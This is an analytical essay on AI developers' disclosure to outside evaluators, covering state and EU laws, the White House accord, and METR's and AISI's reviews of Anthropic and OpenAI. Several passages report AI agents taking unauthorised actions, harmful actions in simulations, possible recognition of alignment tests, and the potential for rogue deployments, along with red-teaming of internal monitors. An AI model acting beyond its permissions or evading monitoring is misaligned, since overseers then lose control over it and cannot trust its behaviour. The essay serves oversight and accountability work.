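A stock market listing could still affect when evaluators publish. A critical report could cut Anthropic's market value by billions of dollars in an afternoon, so its lawyers may want a say in the timing. If they made an evaluator wait for the next quarterly results, the public could learn of a danger three months late. The evaluator and the company could instead agree on a publication date before either knows the findings, then release the report to everyone at once while the market is closed. A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop an evaluator from reporting suspected securities fraud to the SEC.

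METR's work at Anthropic overlapped with the company's preparations to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and METR published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before trading began. Investors could therefore read METR's conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind them.

On 10 November Anthropic amended its S-1 registration statement to say that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its expectations and its overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It isn't known whether METR's findings prompted the change. But investors can sue a company over a misleading registration statement without proving that it meant to mislead them, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to resolve any disagreement with METR over its thresholds before selling the shares.

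## What does the law let developers withhold?

Only a few laws directly govern what AI developers must tell people about the dangers of their models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026. California, New York and the EU all let developers keep trade secrets and security details out of public documents, and none of them gives private evaluators a right to see anything.

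### California's conditions for redaction

The California Legislature's *SB 53* covers developers that have trained a model with more than a hundred trillion trillion calculations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the framework must cover risks from models they use only internally. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, states whether outside evaluators were involved.

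A developer may remove passages from these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A useful description of a redaction might say, "We removed two paragraphs on how we filter biology papers out of the training data, because a competitor could copy the method." Readers would learn what the missing text was about, how long it was and why it was removed, but not the method itself. However, a developer has to describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it could write "confidential information removed" and argue that anything more would reveal the secret.

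The permitted grounds cover most of the reasons developers give for secrecy. Training methods are trade secrets, and reasoning traces that a rival could train on probably are too. The public safety ground covers instructions for making weapons. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are not permitted grounds. A developer couldn't redact a finding about self-harm to keep a plaintiff from quoting it, but it could remove users' personal details if privacy law required that.

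Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is harder to match to one of the Act's grounds for withholding. Much of the evidence it removed from METR's November report would probably qualify as trade secrets anyway. Anthropic could also invoke public safety, since it thinks a faster AI race is dangerous, but the Act doesn't settle whether that danger is a valid reason to withhold information.

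SB 53 didn't apply to those cuts because its redaction rules cover documents that a developer publishes to comply with the Act, and the report was METR's. Readers learned of the cuts because of METR's contract, not the law.

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what a developer can achieve by leaving things out. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would probably protect Anthropic's claim that AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", because the company's private central estimate was just below two.

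State officials learn more than the public does. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

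The permission to redact applies only to what a company publishes, so it doesn't cover these reports. California instead protects the companies by exempting the reports from its public records law and by requiring officials to consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before passing an incident report to the legislature or the federal government.

### New York dropped its audit

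According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further by requiring large developers to commission an independent third-party audit of their safety protocols every year, publish a redacted summary of the audit and send a report to the state. They would also have had to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to the unredacted protocols.

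New York's governor negotiated amendments to the RAISE Act and signed them on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final law does not require a third-party audit and sets lower fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Its redaction rules closely match California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years.

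New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours. It is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and share enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An office that reads these documents every year may notice when a company's redactions grow, which a busy attorney general might miss.

Congress could still override both states' laws. It has tried before, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation.

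### What Brussels can see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. To qualify, evaluators must have the right expertise and adequate security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. Under the Code, the risk of theft or leaks is therefore a reason to choose evaluators carefully, but it doesn't give developers general permission to do without them.

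After release, signatories also promise to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators who publish findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as not misusing users' data. A company can normally ask an evaluator to delay publication by at most 30 business days, which is much better for evaluators than a contract that lets the company veto publication.

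The Code requires less disclosure to the public. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can remove anything that would make their safeguards less effective, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a looser phrase than "trade secrets". Unlike developers in California, they don't have to describe what they removed. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full model report unless national security law requires redactions.

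Companies can be fairly confident that the AI Office will keep the report secret. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Anthropic could reasonably say that Liam Byrne's committee in London offers no comparable protection.

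### Turning "appropriate" access into levels

The Code says only that "appropriate" access for evaluators may mean "best practice", "the state of the art", or some more innovative process. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they believe correspond to those three standards:

| | Level 1 ("best practice") | Level 2 ("state of the art") | Level 3 ("more innovative") |
|---|---|---|---|
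| The model | Asking questions and reading replies, possibly with raw reasoning and safeguards off | Also the probability of each possible next word, some internal signals, and retraining on the evaluator's data | Full view of the internals, with power to change them |
| Training data | Topics excluded, and included topics that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Share of such data, and how much passed the filters | Full composition, selection methods and supervised searches |
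| The developer's own tests | Yes-or-no statements | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of them, and of known weaknesses | Their design and measured performance | The filters themselves, and the data used to train them |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

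More access makes an evaluation more rigorous mainly by letting evaluators find abilities that a shallower test would miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 500 attempts. An evaluator at level 1 who asks 100 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator at level 2 can ask once and read the probability directly.

Level 3 adds methods that don't depend on the model's answers. The evaluator can look inside the network for signs that the model represents something as a lie, or alter the model's internal state to bring out behaviour that prompts never trigger.

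Each step also gives a thief or a dishonest evaluator more that they could misuse. With full access to the model's internals, a skilled attacker might reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably reduce these risks and don't treat them as a reason to refuse deep access.

The Code also says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer test can delay a release, and the model may change so much during those four weeks that the evaluator tests a different version from the one released.

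The proposal has no legal force, but even a company that didn't follow it could use its levels to describe the access it gave. Readers would learn more from "we gave the evaluator level 1 access" than from "we gave the evaluator appropriate access." The main weakness is that each level combines access to the model with information about the company. Someone studying whether staff would notice a misbehaving model needs the internal documents of level 3 but only level 1 access to the model. A developer could refuse level 3 access by citing the risk to its weights, even though this evaluator never asked to see them.

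Calling level 1 "best practice" may also encourage developers to stop there. At that level, an evaluator could find that the model scored badly with its safeguards off, and would still have to accept the company's yes-or-no statement on whether its own tests gave the same result.

### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law on what developers must disclose about their models' dangers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The company leaders were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not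 sign.

Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check this too, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports.

The "super intelligence" safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies isn't legally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord lists steps companies "should" take and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, which is discouraging for outside evaluators.

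Under the four layers, the outsider's findings go to the company's own board. The layers don't require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, and they don't specify how much the outsider may see. A company could also choose an auditor instead of an evaluator. It could hire an accounting firm to confirm that its monitoring software runs and that staff answer its alerts, and the firm might never read a reasoning trace.

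*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already do some of what they pledged. METR's exercise earlier in the year didn't include xAI or Nvidia, so the accord may change more at those two. The article also quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

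All six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The government also keeps some of its own testing rules secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House said in August it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release, and that only selected companies would know the details. Agreements give federal testers access that the public doesn't have. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, and NIST, its parent agency, says developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none.

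### Who checks the redactions?

| Rules | What developers may keep from the public | What officials receive | Who could challenge a cut | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Incident reports | The new office or the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
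| EU AI Act and Code | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The full model report, from companies that signed the Code | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| White House accord | Anything | Nothing | Nobody | None |

California's attorney general can sue over an unjustified redaction, arguing that the published document doesn't comply with the Act. But the developer keeps the full text, so the attorney general would have to suspect a problem and then demand the unredacted document. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, because the Act defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with a valuable secret would rather risk the fine than publish the secret. The bad publicity from a lawsuit may be the stronger deterrent.

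The European arrangement is better in this respect, because the AI Office can compare the public summary with the full report. It can't fine a company for breaking the Code alone, which is voluntary, but it can act if the company has also broken the AI Act. The Act's fines for general-purpose models, available since August 2026, also cover giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information and refusing it access to a model. The AI Office may not have enough staff to check summaries line by line.

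An evaluator that a developer refuses cannot sue under any of these rules. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53's publication and reporting rules. According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face hack refers to the Act but alleges a violation of California's computer-fraud law instead. In Europe, an evaluator could complain to the AI Office that a company had broken its promises, and the office would decide whether to act.

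California protects a developer's own safety staff more than it protects evaluators. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and can sue if the company retaliates. An embedded evaluator doing similar work isn't an employee, so the Act doesn't protect them. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections.

The closest thing outside evaluators have to an enforceable right of access is in the AI Act. If a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, the Commission can evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a company that refuses. Someone from METR or Apollo Research could in principle be one of those experts, but they would be exercising the Commission's right, and Article 78 would bind them to secrecy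 too.

California and New York could copy part of this without hiring evaluators by requiring developers to deposit the unredacted text with the state instead of only keeping it themselves. If officials compared even one document in ten with its public version, every company would have a reason to redact carefully. Hackers could then also target the state's copy, so the state would have to guard it at least as well as METR does.

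## Are the stated reasons the real ones?

When a developer refuses an evaluator, it usually says that someone, such as a rival, a thief or a terrorist, might misuse the information. It may also have motives it prefers not to mention. Helping an evaluator takes staff time, a long test can delay a release, and the results might make the company look bad, perhaps worse than its competitors. Companies almost never give these reasons, so the evidence for them comes from stray remarks, the timing of decisions and evaluators' accounts, and some of it is weak.

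### Staff time

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested Claude 2 before Anthropic released it. Anthropic said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support on our end", but didn't say what that support was. A former METR worker later explained online, warning that the account was oversimplified. According to this account, Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that run its models, and it was a nuisance to keep a model running reliably for METR during the overhaul, with proper access controls and enough capacity for a lot of requests. Both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact. The former worker thought that sharing a model is "a button you click" once the systems are in place.

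Both sides agree the work was real, but Anthropic's remark makes it sound like an unavoidable part of working with evaluators, whereas the METR worker attributes it to the rebuilding. The worker's account is one person's memory, and evaluators naturally want access to sound easy. But it fits later events fairly well, since four companies were sharing their internal models with METR by early 2026. In 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though he may not have been talking only about engineering.

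Sharing context takes more staff time than sharing a model, because somebody has to find the documents and answer questions, but the time is modest. If each of METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic took a researcher an hour, plus an hour to prepare, the total was about 30 hours, less than one person's working week. Deciding what to redact probably took longer. But only a few people at a company understand how it trained a model, and they are busiest just before a release. That justifies asking an evaluator to come in a quieter month, but not refusing altogether.

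Some developers may also think evaluators aren't worth the trouble. One person recalled a lab employee saying that evaluators are very slow and that the lab is far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. The remark is second-hand, but the employee may well have been right. Even so, that is no reason to refuse an evaluator confirming the developer's own results, because a lab can't do that independently.

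### Release dates

If a developer expects a new model to bring in an extra $100 million a month, waiting four weeks for an outside test would cost it nearly that much, and more if a rival launched first. The EU's Code of Practice recommends a test of about four weeks, but Anthropic gave evaluators less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

There is no evidence that Anthropic cut that test short to avoid bad results, and a company in a hurry would have done the same. But a developer that wants outside testing can start it early. In September 2025, the month Sonnet 4.5 came out, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). A deadline is therefore a decent excuse for a short final test, but it doesn't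 explain why an evaluator saw nothing before the final week.

### Bad findings and comparisons

The former METR worker qualified the remark about the button by adding that a developer has to trust the evaluator not to leak information or "soil your reputation without good cause". No one involved has come much closer to naming reputation as a reason for refusing access.

Comparison with rivals makes the problem worse. In the incident the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took nearly all the unauthorised actions. Anyone could read AISI's figures as a ranking of companies, though AISI wasn't ranking them, and a company that had given AISI nothing to test would not have appeared. So even a developer with fairly safe models may prefer to stay out unless its competitors take part too. METR's exercise with four companies partly dealt with this by letting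 any of them leave without an announcement.

Developers do publish bad news about themselves. According to Ticong, Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs in one simulation, and in roughly 80% of Mythos 5's. A company that wanted to hide such behaviour could have withheld both figures. But a company that reports on itself chooses the test, the date and the comparison, and Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with its own older and worse model. An outside evaluator might have compared it with OpenAI's latest model instead.

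### What METR left out

An evaluator that expects to need access from a company again may hold back criticism without being censored. METR admitted in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need to stay on good terms with the developers influenced how hard it resisted redactions, and that it sometimes left out weak claims that were unflattering.

Each of those omissions may have been reasonable, since careful writers often cut weak claims. But METR may have been less ready to cut weak claims that flattered the companies. If an evaluator has ten weak claims, five flattering and five unflattering, and cuts four unflattering ones and one flattering one, every remaining sentence is defensible. The report still makes the company look better than the evidence does. Readers can't tell how large this effect was in METR's case, and METR may not know either.

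The admission is credible because METR had little to gain from it. It doesn't suggest that the companies asked for anything to be left out, and a journalist or regulator would find no record of a refusal. It makes sense to give METR's criticisms in such a report more weight than the absence of criticism.

### Signs of a pretext

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can check whether its behaviour fits the reason it gives.

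The first thing to check is what the company shares with commercial partners. If a developer says that a model without its usual safeguards is too dangerous to share outside the company, but dozens of business partners already use one, its worry must be about the evaluator in particular. That worry may still be legitimate, for example if the partners have better security than the evaluator.

A competitor's willingness to share the same information is weaker evidence about whether a company's stated reason is real. Four companies have let METR read raw reasoning traces, so a fifth that called this impossible would need to explain why its case is different. But sharing is riskier for some companies than for others. A lab that has fallen behind risks little by sharing its training methods because competitors have little reason to copy them.

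The age of withheld information can help show whether a developer's stated reason is the real one, because most of the harms developers cite fade with time. Training methods lose their competitive value within a year or two, and a way past a model's safeguards stops being useful once the developer has fixed it. If a lab still refused in 2026 to tell an evaluator the size of a model from 2023, competition would not be a good enough reason. Embarrassment and legal liability can last much longer, so an indefinite refusal suggests that one of them is the cause.

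The most useful sign is how the company responds to an offer of confidentiality. If an evaluator offers to read a document in the company's office and leave without notes, and the company still refuses, it probably isn't worried about a leak, unless the document contains a valuable idea that is easy to remember. Anthropic did well here with its risk report on an early version of Mythos. It made the redacted passages available to its technical staff, and promised to share them with some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's answer to Liam Byrne's request for a confidential copy of METR's report will be another test.

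### Why did Anthropic turn AISI away?

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test it before launch, though it had let comparable American organisations do so. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times said this was the first time anyone had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

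Anthropic didn't publicly explain the refusal. The closest it came was in its launch announcement, which said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to extend access to others, including foreign partners (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model".

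The British government responded politely to the refusal. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and that no country could tackle these risks alone. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. They could do little else, because AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* points out (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the refusal a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, so American testing wouldn't fully replace AISI's.

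The signs of a pretext rule out some explanations. Anthropic's commercial partners had Mythos 5.1, so it wasn't too dangerous to share outside the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Fable 5.1, which went on general sale at the same time, as the same model with stricter safeguards. OpenAI, a competitor, had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI had also kept Anthropic's secrets before, including security information, so a confidential arrangement already existed and fear of leaks explains very little.

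The innocent explanation is that Anthropic was doing what its government wanted. It had good reason to be careful, because in June the US had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that it had to suspend both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, and that it restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations only after the government approved. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September but still didn't have Mythos 5.1, which also fits this explanation.

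The less flattering explanation is that AISI had just embarrassed Anthropic. Ticong points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to American organisations, and asks why Mythos 5.1 was different. One change was that AISI had since published its report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. But the same report supports another innocent explanation, which is that AISI's test environment had let the agents reach real people. Anthropic paused some outside tests of its models' hacking skills after the incident, and AISI was still improving its security in October.

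The government's request is the most likely explanation. An American official described the policy to reporters, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have had METR's team working inside the company that same month if it mainly feared scrutiny. But the official's claim that the policy covered every new model conflicts with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, so the request may have been stricter for Anthropic or come later than the official implied. Anthropic could have clarified this, unless the government had asked it not to.

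In October the US administration dropped its request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If AISI now gets Anthropic's new models as early as it gets OpenAI's, the theory that Anthropic was punishing a critic will look much weaker.

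### What did contact with METR have to do with OpenAI's dismissals?

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It didn't describe the information, but said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

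*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports the researchers' side. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

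The two accounts are closer than they sound. Korbak may have been fired over messages to METR, and OpenAI may sincerely regard those messages as mishandled information. Korbak and OpenAI disagree about whether he did anything wrong. The evidence that METR was a factor is Korbak's own statement, which concerns only his case. Balesni's work seems to have involved other companies, and less is known about why OpenAI dismissed Wang.

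OpenAI could plausibly have an innocent explanation. A company that invites investigators in still needs rules about who tells them what. If an employee sent METR a customer's private data, or technical details of an unreleased model that had nothing to do with the hack, OpenAI could reasonably object even though METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. It might then be unable to explain itself without repeating the secret or publicising a personnel matter. A less innocent possibility is that Korbak may have told METR something true and relevant that OpenAI would have preferred it not to know.

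It is unclear whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one. Nobody outside knows what the information was, so we can't compare it with what OpenAI shares with commercial partners. Anthropic let METR interview its staff that same autumn, which shows that a rival could accept such conversations, but an arranged interview isn't the same as an unsupervised message. METR had published a detailed report on the hack in late August, so by October many of the facts that Korbak could have passed on about it were public. That counts slightly against OpenAI, but Korbak may have broken a rule before the report came out, or discussed something else.

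A confidential check would tell us the most, and it would be easy to arrange because METR already has whatever Korbak sent it. OpenAI could tell METR which messages it objected to without revealing any new secret, and let METR say publicly whether those messages fell within the terms of the investigation. METR has an interest in defending people who talk to it, so a retired judge might be a better choice. If OpenAI refused even a confidential check, its claim about sensitive information would be harder to believe.

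OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors the following month, so it is evidently still willing to work with evaluators. But the firings could still make those assessments less useful. An OpenAI engineer who has read Korbak's account, and doesn't know which rule he broke, has good reason to answer an evaluator's questions as briefly as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing its rules on what staff may tell evaluators, which would reveal nothing about any model.

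## Which agreements have let evaluators see more?

METR's earliest work with the labs, on GPT-4 and Claude, was done under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR called these projects informal pilots and asked people not to say that it had audited either model. By October 2026, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic and could publish without the company's permission. The developers' reasons for secrecy hadn't changed much, but the two sides had found ways around some of them.

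### Reading the uncut risk report

In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted draft of a pilot report on sabotage risk, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would, on their own, take harmful actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible. With both drafts, METR could see what the public version would leave out, and it commented on whether the redactions were fair.

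Anthropic made most of its case with information it was going to publish anyway, but it told some things only to METR, including how much its effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown between models. That growth mattered because Anthropic's argument depended partly on the new models being similar to earlier ones. A competitor could have used the figure to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving. Sharing it privately let METR check the claim of similarity, though readers couldn't.

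METR also asked for written assurances about the models and followed up with questions and staff interviews. Some of the questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether its training methods might make reasoning traces harder to monitor. METR admitted that it had to take many answers on trust and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

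Anthropic and METR did this again for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) appeared in March. According to a later list by METR (2026), Anthropic provided five passages missing from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was less convinced by Anthropic's argument, because it thought the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

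METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report, the original sent on 11 February and a revision from 3 March. It published both reviews and told readers to prefer the review of the original. This is a sensible practice, because otherwise a company could fix the flaws a reviewer found and leave readers thinking there had never been any.

In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different Anthropic document, on whether AI could automate research. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate, partly because Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

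SecureBio, a nonprofit that writes tests of dangerous biological knowledge, reviewed Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons. It received Anthropic's unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and the company answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it.

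This kind of review addresses the worry about trade secrets well, because the reviewer needs to see only a few sensitive passages and the company knows exactly what it has revealed. It also suits dangerous knowledge, since SecureBio's specialists already understand the subject. But the reviewer starts from the developer's argument and may miss a danger that the developer hasn't thought of. METR distinguishes these reviews from an assessment in which it builds its own case.

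### Four rivals in one exercise

The *Frontier Risk Report* was closer to an assessment of that kind. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, looking at each company as a whole rather than at a single model. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made one that would withstand serious security measures.

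METR used the companies' strongest internal models and those models' raw reasoning traces. Each company decided which non-public facts from its private report could appear in the public one. Suppose METR had written in a private report that a company's monitors read 60% of its agents' sessions, and that a person looked at suspicious ones after two days on average. The company could have approved the first fact, refused the second, or let METR publish either without naming the company, but it couldn't change the surrounding text. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, describing this as notice rather than a request for approval, and made only minor edits in response.

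In a summary on backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR says the companies "had no editorial control". The companies didn't control the report's wording or conclusions, but deciding which facts appeared still gave them some control over how convincing the conclusions looked. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

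The terms dealt with two of the developers' worries. Rivals couldn't copy the reasoning traces or learn the trade secrets, because only METR saw them. And a company didn't have to fear coming last in a public ranking, because METR avoided conspicuous comparisons and let anyone withdraw quietly. The second protection kept information from readers, since the public report would have looked exactly the same if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left. A commenter on METR's post remarked that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, and one would expect that sort of bargain to allow silent exits.

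METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and wants clearer standards for what assessors and the public should see. Letting companies withdraw silently was probably a reasonable concession to get four competitors to take part in the first exercise. It would be harder to defend now that all six signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire an outside auditor.

Smaller projects gave evaluators a closer look at a single system. METR's *Updates* describes a staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had suggested the project, and METR used the results in the four-company report. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found a number of new weaknesses.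 Developers have good reason to hide a monitor's design from attackers, but these two let skilled outsiders attack theirs and learned of weaknesses they can fix.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic went furthest on 15 October 2026, when it announced that it was giving six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. They got company hardware and office space, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

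Anthropic excludes some information in advance, and 春夏冬 lists customer data, privileged legal advice and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Each exclusion matches a reason for withholding that holds up fairly well: customers' privacy, legal privilege, and the risk that an evaluator will unintentionally carry a secret to another developer. Anthropic adds that architecture is usually of little use in judging risk. If it becomes relevant, staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

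The contract guards against leaks in two more ways. The team works on Anthropic's hardware, which keeps the material out of METR's network, and the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, is walled off from the team. This separation goes beyond METR's usual practice of limiting sensitive information to the people who need it. The drawback is that colleagues who might have spotted a mistake in the team's reasoning can't see the evidence.

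The method is also hard to extend, since teams of six at four companies would take up nearly all of METR's technical staff.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, it decides what information they need to answer a narrow question and must approve whatever they publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can ask them to cut certain kinds of information. The highest level, which only METR has reached so far, gives the same publication rights and access similar to an employee's. The other partners have less information and weaker rights to publish, so most of what people have praised in this arrangement applies to one organisation.

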